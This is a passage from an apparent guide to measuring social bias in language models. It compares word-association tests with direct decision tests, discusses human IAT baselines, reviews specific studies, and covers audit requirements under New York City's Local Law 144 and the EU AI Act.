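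The case for association tests is stronger when nobody can list all of a model's uses. People ask a general-purpose model for career advice, school plays, performance reviews and many other things, and direct tests cover only the uses that somebody thought of. If an association test shows a strong link between women and family, a developer might check the model's advice on parental leave before anyone complains about it.

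Such warnings may be most useful for groups that get less attention. Morehouse and colleagues expect that developers have focused on prominent categories, such as gender and race, and on consequential settings, such as hiring and elections. They mention disability, weight and age as areas where efforts to remove bias are less established.

Association tests also cost less to run, although the savings are small for a single use. Gao and colleagues' 48,048 pairs required 96,096 candidate profiles per model. If each profile took a 1,000-token prompt (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes), the test would use about 96 million tokens, compared with 200,000 for a thousand runs of a 200-token word list. At $1 per million tokens, the larger test would cost about $96. The savings matter more to a developer who wants to check hundreds of uses, because someone has to write or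 collect realistic documents for each one.

Association tests that keep the published word lists can be compared with human results from the Implicit Association Test (IAT). Field experiments with résumés provide human baselines for some hiring tests, but most uses of a language model have no comparable baseline.

An association test is useful as an early warning only if it flags unfair uses more often than fair ones. A test that flags 80% of both is useless for this purpose. The test need not predict the exact size of a decision gap. Even a fairly informative test would miss some problems, so a low association score is not a reason to skip the direct test of a high-stakes use.

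Sometimes expressing the stereotype is itself the harm, so the two kinds of test coincide. Suppose a publisher uses a model to write children's stories, and nearly all the surgeons in them are men. Counting the surgeons by gender measures both the model's association and the stereotyped portrayal that reaches children. The auditor still needs prompts like the publisher's, because a model that pairs "surgeon" with "John" in a word test may write more varied characters in a story.

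### What researchers measured and what they claimed

Researchers have often built bias tests without making clear what claim the tests should support. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues reviewed 77 papers that proposed 90 tests based on prompts or templates. For each test, they recorded what the researchers wanted to measure and how they measured it. The kind of bias was unclear in 11% of tests, and the desired behaviour of the model was unclear in 22%.

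In one test, models filled in the missing country in "People who came from ___ are pirates", and a preference for some countries over others counted as ethnic bias. But a model might favour Somalia over Austria partly because Austria has no coast. It is hard to say what an unbiased model should answer, and therefore what the score means.

The review also found mismatches between measurements and claims. In 26% of tests, researchers checked whether text about marginalised groups had lower sentiment, meaning a less positive tone, than other text. They rarely examined whether lower sentiment was linked to harm. A story in which every woman is caring would do well on such a test and still be stereotyped. A model could also pass by producing equally insulting text about everyone.

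In 68% of the tests, the researchers also examined only an upstream model, meaning one not yet adapted to a particular application. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues knew of no study at the time that showed a clear relationship between an upstream model's behaviour and its behaviour in a generative application. Some papers mentioned possible applications without connecting them to the measurement.

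For 71% of tests, the researchers also gave no reason for the terms they used to represent groups, and for 20% they did not list the terms. One paper borrowed "schoolgirl" from earlier work that had paired it with "schoolboy", although only "schoolgirl" has sexual connotations. An auditor who reused that list might mistake a model's response to this one word for a response to gender in general.

These percentages depend partly on the judgement of a single reviewer, who classified most of the papers, and they describe research up to 2023 rather than today's commercial audits. The recommendations from Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues are still useful. They advise researchers to state the outcome they want, how the test measures departures from it, and how that outcome relates to the harm. They also note that tests of free text capture more and are closer to real use than tests with a fixed set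 of possible answers, but are harder to repeat and more sensitive to the model's settings.

### What the law asks auditors to show

For some audits, the law partly determines the claim. Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers may not use an automated employment decision tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year (Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144*, 2023). They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates or employees. The auditor must calculate a selection rate, the share of candidates whom the tool moves forward, for each sex and race or ethnicity category that employers report to the federal government.

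The rule also requires impact ratios, according to AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*. An impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. An association score cannot replace these ratios, because a word test does not produce selection rates.

Impact ratios and decision gaps support different claims. Suppose a tool advances every applicant without a career break and no one else. If 80% of the men and 60% of the women have had no break, the impact ratio for women is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. But the decision gap is zero, because changing the name on a résumé does not change whether it shows a career break. Conversely, a tool that penalises women's names may still select men and women at equal rates if the women who apply are better qualified.

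The source of the data also affects what the auditor can claim. According to Mondaq's *New York City Releases Final Rules Implementing Local Law 144*, if an audit uses test data instead of historical data, its published summary must explain why and describe how the auditor obtained the test data. Selection rates from invented résumés show how the tool treats those résumés, but real applicants may be quite different.

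The European Union's AI Act, which treats recruitment software as high risk, is less specific about numbers. Its data rules, set out on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, require developers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Developers must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases, and their data must take account of the setting in which the system will operate.

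Article 10 does not specify a metric. The documentation rules on the European Commission's *Annex 4* page require signed and dated test reports, the testing procedures, and the metrics used to measure, among other things, "potentially discriminatory impacts". An association test could help a developer examine training text for stereotypes. For evidence of discriminatory impact in recruitment, the developer would need to measure how the system treats candidates, or use a test already shown to predict that treatment.

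These obligations do not yet apply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the category that includes recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. EU lawmakers postponed the original dates in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had appeared, so developers still lack most of the detailed guidance they were supposed to have.

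The same amendment makes some audits easier. An auditor needs sensitive personal data to compare outcomes by ethnicity or disability. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets more developers and users of AI systems process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The permission does not itself oblige anyone to do either, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

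### Four claims and the evidence for them

Most claims in a bias audit are about language, a model's associations, its decisions or harm to people. Claims about allocational harm usually need the most evidence, because a biased recommendation harms applicants only if it affects what happens to them. A recruiter who reads every application might correct the model's bias or add to it. To show representational harm, the auditor needs to know what people actually read. The figures in the example sentences below are invented.

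| Claim about | Evidence it needs | Sentence the evidence would justify |
|---|---|---|
| Language | An association test on a documented collection of text, plus human data if the claim extends to people's attitudes | "In this web text, male names lean more towards career words, as against family words, than female names do." |
| A model's associations | Repeated runs of an association test on the model itself, with several sets of names and words | "Across ten pairs of names, this model assigned 'surgeon' to the man in 94% of runs." |
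| A model's decisions | Decisions on cases identical except for the group signal, using the actual prompt and model version, or a test that has already predicted such decisions accurately | "With this prompt, the model advanced women 2 percentage points more often than men with identical résumés." |
| Harm to people | Evidence about the model's output, plus records of how people used it and what happened to those affected | "The employer interviewed only candidates the model advanced, and 40 men missed interviews they would have got under a woman's name." |

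## Designing and reading a test of human attitudes in language

A claim about human attitudes needs human data as well as text. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether news articles carry the preference for young over old people that many readers show on an Implicit Association Test (IAT). The researcher could work in this order:

1. Choose the human criterion, such as average IAT scores or answers to direct questions.
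2. Choose stimuli (words or pictures) on which people have already been tested.
3. Choose the text or language model that might carry the attitude.
4. Compute the association score.
5. Compare the score with the human data, across many topics if possible.
6. Inspect the separate associations that make up the score.

The criterion comes first because someone who computes dozens of scores and then looks for human data will usually find a result that matches one of them.

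Average IAT scores usually make a better criterion than individual ones, since text by many writers reveals little about how one person differs from another. The number of topics then matters more than the number of people. With one topic, a researcher can check only whether the text and the average score show an association in the same direction, but with many, the researcher can also check whether topics with stronger associations in text have larger average scores.

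### Predicting 95 attitudes from news text

Bhatia and Walasek (2023), in *Predicting implicit attitudes with natural language data*, made this comparison on a large scale. They used about 200,000 complete responses that Project Implicit had collected for 95 IATs. Each IAT measured whether people associate one concept more than another with good or bad words. The pairs included gay and straight people, dogs and cats, astrology and science, and Denzel Washington and Tom Cruise. For each IAT, they averaged the participants' D scores to get one number to predict.

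Bhatia and Walasek measured associations in text using Word2Vec, which learns word vectors by training a small neural network to predict words from their neighbours. Their version was trained on news articles and had 300 numbers for each of more than 3 million words and phrases. They first tried the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) with the pleasant and unpleasant words from the original IAT. They left out the WEAT's division by the standard deviation because they found that it hid real differences in size between IATs. This version of the WEAT explained 13% of the variance in average IAT scores, a correlation of 0.36.

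They then replaced the IAT's words with words from a separate study, in which people had rated 13,915 common words from 1 (very unpleasant) to 9 (very pleasant). Psychologists call such ratings valence norms. The ten most pleasant and ten most unpleasant words predicted IAT scores poorly. Splitting the whole list into a pleasant half and an unpleasant half worked better and explained 20% of the variance in IAT scores.

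Their own method, the Valence Estimation Model (VEM), also uses how pleasant each word is, and not just which half it falls into. It predicts a word's rating from the 300 numbers in its vector:

predicted rating = b₀ + b₁w₁ + b₂w₂ + … + b₃₀₀w₃₀₀

Ridge regression chooses the weights b₁ to b₃₀₀ that minimise

(sum of squared errors in the ratings) + λ × (sum of squared weights)

The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Without it, 300 weights could fit chance patterns in the particular words that people rated. The penalty adds a little bias to the equation so that it varies less from sample to sample, which is the trade-off Shmueli describes. When Bhatia and Walasek repeatedly fitted the weights to nine tenths of the words and predicted the remaining tenth, the predictions explained 62% of the variance in the ratings.

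The VEM predicts an IAT result by subtracting its predicted rating of one concept from its predicted rating of the other. If it gave dogs 6.8 and cats 6.1, the score would be 0.7 in favour of dogs. The VEM is not fitted to any IAT results, so it cannot succeed by copying the scores it is meant to predict.

| Method | Human judgements it uses | Variance in average IAT scores explained |
|---|---|---|
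| WEAT | The IAT's own pleasant and unpleasant words | 13% |
| WEAT with the full valence norms | Rated words, split into two halves | 20% |
| VEM | The same words with their exact ratings | 26% |

The ranking is less certain than the percentages suggest. The VEM's correlation with IAT scores is 0.51, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.65, which includes the WEAT's 0.36. A proper comparison would also have to account for the fact that both methods predict the same IATs. However, Bhatia and Walasek found the same general pattern with GloVe vectors. They also fitted equations to ratings of arousal, anger, fear and other emotions, and these equations predicted IAT scores relatively poorly. This is evidence of construct validity because it suggests that the successful score reflects pleasantness rather than emotion in general.

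### What the better fit costs

The WEAT and the VEM are more alike than they look. Both choose a direction in the space of word vectors and measure how far apart two concepts lie along it. If every vector has length 1, the WEAT without its standard deviation is

(average of X − average of Y) · (average of A − average of B)

where the dot multiplies matching numbers and adds up the results. The direction therefore runs from the average unpleasant word to the average pleasant word. In the VEM, the fitted weights take the place of the second bracket, and the vectors keep their original lengths.

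Anyone can read the WEAT's two lists, object to a word and recompute the score without it. Readers can't examine the VEM's weights this way, because a large weight on the 117th number in a vector has no meaning they could name, and it came from thousands of ratings at once. So even when the goal is to describe human attitudes, the method that predicts those attitudes best is harder to interpret.

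The VEM is easier to read in one respect, because it gives each concept its own predicted rating. Friends and family both get high ratings, while capital punishment and imprisonment both get low ones. The usual WEAT score would show only the difference within each pair. Bhatia and Walasek also point out that researchers using the VEM don't have to choose evaluative words, which their own biases could affect. The VEM depends instead on the people who rated the words, and on whether pleasantness is the right dimension. A study of gender and careers would need different ratings, such as how male or female each job seems.

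The VEM is probably the better choice for estimating attitudes to thousands of concepts. A historian who has to show readers which words produced a finding would do better with word lists, or could use the VEM to make the estimate and the lists to examine it.

### When people saw pictures

The VEM predicted that people would prefer Pepsi to Coke and old people to young people, but the IAT participants showed the opposite preferences. Both of these IATs used pictures, so Bhatia and Walasek had to guess the corresponding words, and looked up "pepsi", "coke", "old people" and "young people". They suspect that the other meanings of "coke", a drug and a fuel, distorted its vector, and that the phrases about age were too rare in the news articles to have reliable vectors.

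The VEM explained 55% of the variance for IATs with word stimuli but only 12% for those with pictures. When participants supplied words for the pictured concepts, the variance explained across all IATs rose from 26% to 32%. Bhatia and Walasek tried this fix after seeing the model's original failures, so it needs a new test.

The researcher studying age and news articles would have run into this problem. Matching an IAT's photographs of faces to two phrases could have led them to conclude that the news favours the old. Caliskan and colleagues instead used the first names of young and old people, and their score at least had the same direction as the human score.

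### Stated attitudes and other languages

Project Implicit had also collected 11 self-report measures for each pair of concepts, such as liking, warmth and overall preference. After correction for 11 comparisons, the VEM significantly predicted only three of them. It best predicted participants' beliefs about how their culture regards the two concepts, explaining 13% of the variance.

This may seem odd, because the VEM learns from ratings that people gave openly. Bhatia and Walasek suggest that most of the rated words are uncontroversial, so people's open ratings agree with their automatic reactions. On contested topics the two differ, and the VEM still follows the associations in language. They did not test this explanation directly, but the VEM predicted IAT scores better for topics on which people reported strong cultural pressure to think a certain way.

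The VEM also added information that the self-reports lacked. Stated preference alone explained 24% of the variance in IAT scores, and adding the VEM raised this to 41%. In a factor analysis, which groups measures that vary together, personal attitudes formed one group, beliefs about other people's attitudes formed another, and the VEM and the IAT formed a third. Bhatia and Walasek overstate this result when they call it "unequivocal evidence" that language tracks implicit attitudes in particular, because a group of only two measures largely restates the correlation between them.

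Charlesworth and Cunningham (2024), in *Echoes of Culture*, reached a similar result with 55 topics and about 100,000 English-speaking Americans. Morehouse and colleagues cite this study for the link between word vectors and implicit, but not explicit, attitudes. The link with implicit attitudes also held across 200 years of English books and in most of the study's 53 other languages.

Because old books and foreign text also correlate with the scores of present-day Americans, a researcher cannot tell from a high correlation whose attitudes a text reflects. Many of the preferences may be widespread, and some of the topics, such as dogs and cats or love and money, have little to do with social groups. To show that a newspaper reflects its own readers' attitudes, a researcher would need to find that its text matches their attitudes better than other people's.

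Lewis and Lupyan (2020) came closer to this design by comparing 25 languages on one topic. Speakers of languages with stronger statistical links between gender and career tended to have stronger gender associations, both implicit and explicit. Language may therefore reflect stated attitudes quite well when the comparison is between populations, even if it reflects them poorly when the comparison is between topics. Lewis and Lupyan consider it possible that language shapes people's associations, but the correlation could also arise because people's associations shape their language.

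### Choosing the text or the model

*Modelling Implicit Bias in Gender–Career Associations* (Porshnev, Kiy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it is wise to choose the largest language model available. The study used 25 models in 675 variants and the response times of 802,070 people in the United States and Britain who had completed the gender-career IAT between 2005 and 2021. The models ranged from simple counts of neighbouring words to twelve large language models (LLMs) from the Llama and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

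The researchers measured distances between the words' vectors in each LLM, without prompting it for answers. They then checked whether the distance between a stimulus, such as Rebecca, and a category word, such as career, predicted people's average response time. Each analysis controlled for the country and the word's frequency, length and number of syllables, because these affect how fast people read.

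| Type of model | Average correlation with response times, ignoring sign | Best correlation, ignoring sign | Variants that clearly improved predictions in both halves of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs | 0.459 | 0.659 | 50% |
| Word counts, including GloVe | 0.216 | 0.535 | 26% |
| Word2Vec | 0.208 | 0.597 | 29% |
| Short word sequences (n-grams) | 0.177 | 0.491 | 13% |

The LLMs lead in this table, but not when models are ranked by how much they add to predictions from word length, frequency and the other basic features. Nine of the ten best variants in that ranking were Word2Vec models. The top variant, trained on about 200 million words of British television subtitles, narrowly beat the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Models trained on the subtitles also did better on average than those trained on a web collection ten times as large. The LLMs' high correlations may therefore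 partly reflect information that a researcher could get from word length and frequency.

A more serious problem is the direction of the correlations. For most of the simpler models, people responded more slowly when the words were further apart, as expected if distance reflects a weak association. For the LLMs and GloVe, people consistently responded faster when the words were further apart. The table doesn't show this because Porshnev and colleagues reported correlations without their signs to make the models easier to compare. Researchers could use a reliable negative correlation to forecast response times as easily as a positive one, but anyone who interpreted distance in an LLM as the weakness of a human association would get the human result backwards.

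Porshnev and colleagues considered whether training LLMs to avoid bias had caused the reversal. GloVe shows the same pattern without any such training, so this cannot be the main cause. They also noticed that LLMs separate personal names from ordinary nouns much more sharply than simpler models do, and that people sort names faster than nouns. These differences have nothing to do with gender, but they could explain why LLMs fit the response times so well. They do not explain the correlation's direction, because the paper describes names as having both shorter distances and faster responses, which would produce a positive correlation.

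The results were almost identical in two random halves of the participants, which shows that the average response times are precise. But both halves sorted the same words, so the findings may not hold for new names. The study also covers only one IAT topic and open models that are now well behind the best. Porshnev, Wingfield and colleagues (2026) again found that older models such as Word2Vec generally did better than LLMs in *Testing for the Role of Linguistic Distributional Knowledge*, a follow-up analysis of 4.7 million individual responses.

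The type of text can matter as much as its size. In *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, Bommasani and Liang (2024) measured gender associations for several occupations across different sources. "Librarian" leaned towards women in Word2Vec and GloVe but towards men in Wikipedia. They attribute the Wikipedia result to the librarians it mentions, many of whom held prominent posts historically filled by men, such as Librarian of Congress. A researcher who treated Wikipedia as a sample of everyday attitudes would misread that score.

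### Taking a score apart

A researcher who has found a match with human data still needs to know which associations produced it. The Multilevel Embedding Association Test (ML-EAT), from Wolfe and colleagues, reports a WEAT at three levels:

- **Level 1** is the usual effect size d.
- **Level 2** gives each target group its own effect size. For female names, it is their mean similarity to career words minus their mean similarity to family words, divided by the standard deviation across all the career and family words.
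- **Level 3** lists the four average similarities, such as female names with family words, and their standard deviations.

At Level 2, each group can lean significantly towards one attribute, towards the other, or towards neither, so two groups can form nine patterns. Wolfe and colleagues call a pattern divergent if the groups lean towards different attributes, uniform if they lean towards the same one, singular if only one group leans, and non-directional if neither does.

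Two of the original WEAT results have practically the same d but different patterns:

| Test | d | First group | Second group | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasant and unpleasant | 1.50 | Flowers: 0.60, towards pleasant | Insects: −0.69, towards unpleasant | Divergent |
| European American and African American names, pleasant and unpleasant | 1.49 | European American names: 0.35, not significant | African American names: −0.39, not significant | Non-directional |

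Level 3 shows how this happens. Flowers have an average similarity of 0.10 to pleasant words and 0.06 to unpleasant ones, while insects have 0.08 and 0.13. The differences are 0.04 and −0.05, so the groups are 0.09 apart. European American names have similarities of 0.11 and 0.08, and African American names have 0.00 and 0.01, so these groups are only 0.04 apart. But the names vary less among themselves than the flowers and insects do, and dividing by this smaller spread gives almost the same d.

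The flower result supports the claim that the text links flowers with pleasantness and insects with unpleasantness. The result for names supports only the claim that European American names lean more towards pleasant words than African American names do. It does not show that the text links African American names with unpleasantness. In the three race tests, these names had close to zero similarity to every attribute list, which Wolfe and colleagues attribute to the names being rare in the training text. This is a different form of bias, and they suggest remedying it with more representative text.

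The gender-career test has the largest d (1.81) and a singular pattern. Female names lean strongly towards family (−1.39), while male names show no significant lean either way (0.31). "Web text links women with family" is therefore a better summary than "web text links men with career". None of the tests involving social groups was divergent, although people often describe such results as if they were. A non-significant Level 2 result does not prove that an association is absent, particularly when the word lists are short.

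Separate scores can also change the account of a historical trend. Wolfe and colleagues tested mathematics and the arts against male and female words in books from each decade since the 1810s. On the separate scores, the arts were significantly linked with women in the 1920s, but neither subject was significantly linked with either gender in the 1990s. The usual d fell to 0.07 around 1960 and rose to 1.25 in the 1990s, which on its own would suggest that the stereotypes of the 1920s had returned.

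Level 3 can show that a score is not worth interpreting. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, almost every average similarity was between 0.97 and 0.99, regardless of the words compared. All the vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, so an effect size would have magnified tiny differences. In the largest version, the averages ranged from 0.18 to 0.49, and the scores were more consistent with human results.

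The ML-EAT cannot correct for poorly chosen words. Porshnev and colleagues note that "business" is closer to "family" than to "career" in GloVe, perhaps because people often write about family businesses. The word would then shift a gender-career score for reasons unrelated to gender, and a researcher would find this only by looking at individual words.

### Comparing associations with employment

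Researchers sometimes check association scores against employment figures, which are easier to obtain than data on attitudes. Bommasani and Liang did so for their word-vector measure, one of five they built. All five define social bias as the difference between the associations in a text or model and a reference that the researcher must state. To calculate it, the researcher measures how strongly a concept goes with each group, converts the strengths into shares that add up to 1, and sums the absolute differences from the reference shares.

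Suppose "nurse" has an association of 0.30 with women and 0.20 with men. The shares are 0.60 and 0.40. If the reference is equal association, the bias is

|0.60 − 0.50| + |0.40 − 0.50| = 0.20

If the reference is a workforce in which 90% of nurses are women, the bias is

|0.60 − 0.90| + |0.40 − 0.10| = 0.60

The text links nursing too closely with women by the equal standard, but not closely enough by the workforce standard. Stating the reference prevents a researcher from switching between these claims without noticing. The workforce comparison needs some caution because 0.60 is a share of cosine similarity and 90% is a share of people, so the two may not be on the same scale. Counts of passages that mention male and female nurses, which the framework also allows, would be easier to compare with a workforce.

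The reference can also be a model's training text. Bommasani and Liang found that GPT-2's internal representations had stronger gender associations than its training text for five of eight occupational words, but that the text it generated was, on average, slightly less biased than the training text. A score computed from a model's internal representations is therefore an uncertain guide even to the stereotypes in the text it generates.

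The employment check compared word vectors with US labour statistics on 104 professions. One comparison tracked the average gender bias by decade through the twentieth century, and the other compared professions with one another in 2010. Earlier measures were also tested, including the WEAT, a 2018 cosine measure from Garg and colleagues, and a 2019 measure from Manzini and colleagues.

| Measure | Correlation with gender trends over the century | Correlation across professions in 2010 |
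|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and Liang | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Garg and colleagues (cosine) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| WEAT | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Manzini and colleagues | −0.65 | 0.19 |

The new measure did best on the historical trend but worse than two older measures across professions. The historical figures cover only about ten decades, and two quantities that both change steadily over a century will often correlate even if they are unrelated. The comparison across professions is a harder test. The WEAT's correlation of 0.51 in that comparison is well below the 0.90 that Caliskan and colleagues found with 50 occupations, so the choice of occupations, vectors and scoring evidently matters a lot.

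The Manzini measure fails because, as Bommasani and Liang show, it adds a word's similarities to men and women when it should subtract one from the other. "Scientist" would get a high bias score for being close to both. A researcher could have found this fault by reading the formula, before collecting any employment data.

A test of attitudes needs to be validated against data on what people think or how they respond. Even a perfect correlation with employment data would not validate it, because a stereotype can be wrong about the workforce. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, found that women are represented as younger than men across occupations, although US Census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men. A test that correctly detected this stereotype would therefore disagree with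 the census. Employment data are suited to testing whether language reflects the labour market.

### Whether a model can have an implicit bias

Researchers who adapt the IAT for language models often adopt its vocabulary too. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) liken models that pass explicit bias tests to people who endorse equality but show subtle biases, and call the models' remaining bias "implicit".

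Morehouse and colleagues doubt that the distinction between individual and socially shared beliefs applies to language models. One of their objections is that a model trained on text from a vast number of people has no individual beliefs.

Their other objection is about control. Psychologists expect implicit bias to affect even people who report no bias, because it is relatively automatic and hard to suppress. If a model rejects the statement "Women are bad at managing people" but pairs women's names with the home, its developers may simply have trained it on such statements and not on word pairs. The human analogy would be somewhat more plausible if a model's pairings changed when it reasoned at length before answering.

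One reply is that the terms describe only the method of measurement. Charlesworth and Cunningham write of "implicitly measured" attitudes, which leaves open what the scores reflect. Porshnev and colleagues likewise see no need to settle whether the IAT measures associations, bias or unconscious attitudes before modelling its results. On this view, a model has an implicit bias if an indirect test detects one, whether or not automatic processes are involved.

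Using "implicit" to describe only the method answers the objections. But the term then gives no reason to expect that the bias is hard to control or will affect the model's decisions, and those implications are much of what makes it sound alarming. Morehouse and colleagues prefer to distinguish direct from indirect tests. A direct test might ask a model which race it prefers, while an indirect one might disguise its purpose with a cover story or have the model choose the best word for a sentence.

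"Indirect" is a better term than "implicit" for an audit, because it is much less likely to suggest an unconscious mind. But a test that is indirect for people may not be indirect for a model. The IAT is famous, and a model trained on many descriptions of it may recognise the test from a list of men's and women's names beside words for career and family.

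## Designing a test to predict a model's decisions

A test of attitudes starts from words that people have already sorted or rated. A test of a model's decisions has to start from the decisions. For the hospital that screens nursing applicants with a language model, the auditor could proceed in this order:

| Step | What the hospital's auditor might do |
|---|---|
| Name the use and the people affected | The model reads one application at a time and recommends whether to interview. The people affected are the male and female applicants. |
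| Define the criterion | The gap in interview recommendations between applications that differ only in the applicant's gender, with a rule for counting refusals. |
| Match the test to it | Use the names from the applications, the qualities the hospital looks for, and one applicant at a time. |
| Measure the two separately | Run the association test and the screening decisions in different conversations, so that neither answer can influence the other. |
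| Keep some cases back | Choose the words and names using some job advertisements, and check the predictions on the rest. |

The last step needs many cases, because one score and one decision gap cannot show whether scores predict gaps. The auditor could compute both for each of 60 job advertisements, design the test on 40 and predict the gaps for the other 20. Comparing those predictions with the actual gaps would show how much of the fit to the first 40 was luck.

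The audit also has to measure each gap precisely enough for a test to predict it. Suppose the model treats the man and the woman differently in 5% of pairs. The standard error of the gap is then about √(0.05/n), where n is the number of pairs. That is 1 percentage point with 500 pairs and 0.5 points with 2,000. If the true gaps vary by only a point or two between advertisements, 500 pairs for each would leave so much noise that even a good test could appear to fail.

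### Word pairings and workshop leaders

Bai and colleagues designed both a test and a matching criterion, so their study shows the benefits and difficulties of this approach. In their LLM Word Association Test, a model receives two group labels and a shuffled list of words. In the gender-career version, the labels might be Julia and Ben, and the list has seven words about home and family, such as "parents" and "wedding", and seven about work, such as "salary" and "office". The model must write one of the two names after each word. The order of the names also varies at random, so that a tendency to choose whichever name comes first is not mistaken for a stereotype.

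The LLM Relative Decision Test puts the same contrast into a small scenario. One prompt asks the model to write short profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple who are running a workshop on weddings and another on management. It then asks who should lead which workshop. A decision that follows the stereotype scores 1 and one that reverses it scores 0, so an average of 0.5 means no preference. The test is "relative" because the model compares two people. Bai and colleagues chose this format because psychologists have found that comparisons reveal implicit bias better than separate judgements do.

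### Two ways to score the same answer

The word test's printed formula, with Julia and Ben as the labels, is

score = (Julia's family words / all Julia's words) + (Ben's work words / all Ben's words) − 1

It runs from −1, a complete reversal of the stereotype, to 1, a complete match. Bai and colleagues illustrate it with a model that gives Julia 3 of the 7 family words and Ben 6 of the 7 work words. They calculate 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29, but this divides by the length of each word list. Julia has also received the remaining work word, which makes four words in all, and Ben has received the other four family words, which makes ten. The printed formula therefore gives

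3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = 0.35

The two calculations agree whenever each name receives half the words. In one of GPT-4's answers on gender and science, "girl" received five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" received the reverse. Both calculations score this answer 0.43. But if Julia received a single family word and Ben received everything else, the printed formula would give 1/1 + 7/13 − 1 = 0.54, while the other calculation would give 0.14.

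The error is probably in the example. Bai and colleagues state in their supplement that they used the printed formula, and their tables support this. Perfectly stereotyped answers score 0.997 or 0.998 instead of 1, as they would if the code added 0.01 to each denominator. Programmers often do this to avoid dividing by zero, which could happen with the printed formula if a name received no words, but not when dividing by the length of a fixed list. An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), contains the same mismatch, so anyone who has copied the example by hand may have scores that are not comparable with the published ones. The researchers have released their code, and an auditor should check it before reusing the test.

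### Results for eight models

Bai and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, two Claude 3 models and four open models based on Llama. All eight are now several generations old. The tests covered 21 stereotypes: nine about race, four about gender, three about religion and five about health, a category that includes age, weight and food. They ran four versions of each test 50 times on each model, for a total of 33,600 word-association prompts.

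On average, the models' associations and decisions were both stereotypical. Bai and colleagues report bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes in each test, though the two exceptions differed between tests. For sexual orientation, the bias favoured gay people. The decisions were less skewed than the word pairings, and in three of the versions the models followed the stereotype 62% to 64% of the time. Models refused about 20% of the decision prompts but none of the word tests. *Investigating Implicit Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) extended both tests to more than 50 models and found that newer or larger models were not automatically less biased. Some, including models in the Llama series, had higher scores than their predecessors.

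The averages hide large differences between stereotypes. The next table gives some results from Bai and colleagues' supplement, averaged over the models that answered. The word scores come from the original wording. The first set of decisions used a new scenario for each stereotype, and the second used the original scenarios with synonyms for the attribute words.

| Stereotype | Word score (−1 to 1) | Stereotypical decisions, new scenario | Stereotypical decisions, synonyms |
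|---|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" with bad and good words | 0.71 | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Disability with bad words | 0.63 | 60.9% | 44.4% |
| Gender and career | 0.36 | 68.0% | 70.5% |
| Gender and power | 0.26 | 48.0% | 71.7% |
| Asian names or accents | −0.03 | 87.4% | 80.7% |

The last row shows that a low association score does not rule out biased decisions. The models showed no overall tendency to pair Asian surnames with unpleasant words, yet they steered the Asian candidate towards the lower-status job more than 80% of the time. Results for Black, Hispanic and Arab candidates were similar. People may consider a group pleasant and still not picture its members as executives, so a word test using job titles or words about leadership would have matched the job decision more closely than one about pleasantness. The larger evaluation also differed from the word test in identifying candidates'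 groups by accent instead of name.

The power row shows a problem with the criterion. Changing the scenario and words moved the result from no bias to a strong bias, and GPT-4's own figure went from 26% to 70%. No test could predict both results from one word score. Before looking for a predictor, an auditor should therefore check that the decision gap is stable under small changes that ought not to matter.

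Refusals make the criterion harder to interpret. Only four of the eight models contributed to the 55.0% in the first row, because the other four gave no usable answers. Leaving refusals out might be reasonable in a study of stereotypes, but a nurse may lose an interview whether the model rejects the application or refuses to assess it.

### How much the word score says about the decision

To connect the two tests, Bai and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 617 responses from GPT-4. This method predicts the odds of an outcome, meaning its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Their equation is

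log(odds of a stereotypical decision) = 0.457 + 0.986 × word score

Raising the word score by 1 multiplies the odds of a discriminatory decision by e^0.986 = 2.68, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.1 to 3.4. Bai and colleagues describe this as an increase in the "chance" of such a decision, but the probability rises by a smaller factor. If the odds were even at a score of 0, they would be 2.68 to 1 at a score of 1, so the probability would rise from 50% to 73%, a factor of 1.46.

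In fact the odds were not even at 0. The equation's first number, 0.457, means that GPT-4 tended to make stereotypical decisions even after a balanced set of word pairings:

| Word score | Predicted chance of a stereotypical decision |
|---|---|
| −1 | 37% |
| 0 | 61% |
| 0.4 (about GPT-4's average) | 70% |
| 1 | 81% |

The relationship is real but loose. About 70% of all the decisions were stereotypical, so always predicting a stereotypical decision, without using the word test, would have been right about 70% of the time. The equation would change that prediction only for scores below −0.46, where the model had largely reversed the stereotype. Bai and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that they report the strength of the association and not the accuracy of predictions, which they describe as standard practice in social science. An auditor who wants to predict decisions also needs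 the accuracy, measured on decisions that were not used to fit the equation.

The word test predicted decisions better than word vectors did. Its correlation with individual decisions was 0.35, compared with 0.19 for a score based on vectors from a separate OpenAI model, used because GPT-4's own vectors are not public. When Bai and colleagues averaged the results for each stereotype, the correlations rose to 0.65 and 0.47. With Llama 3 8B, whose internal vectors they could examine, the word test again predicted decisions and the vectors did not. But that analysis had only 133 usable responses, and the confidence interval for the coefficient ran from 0.09 to 1.81.

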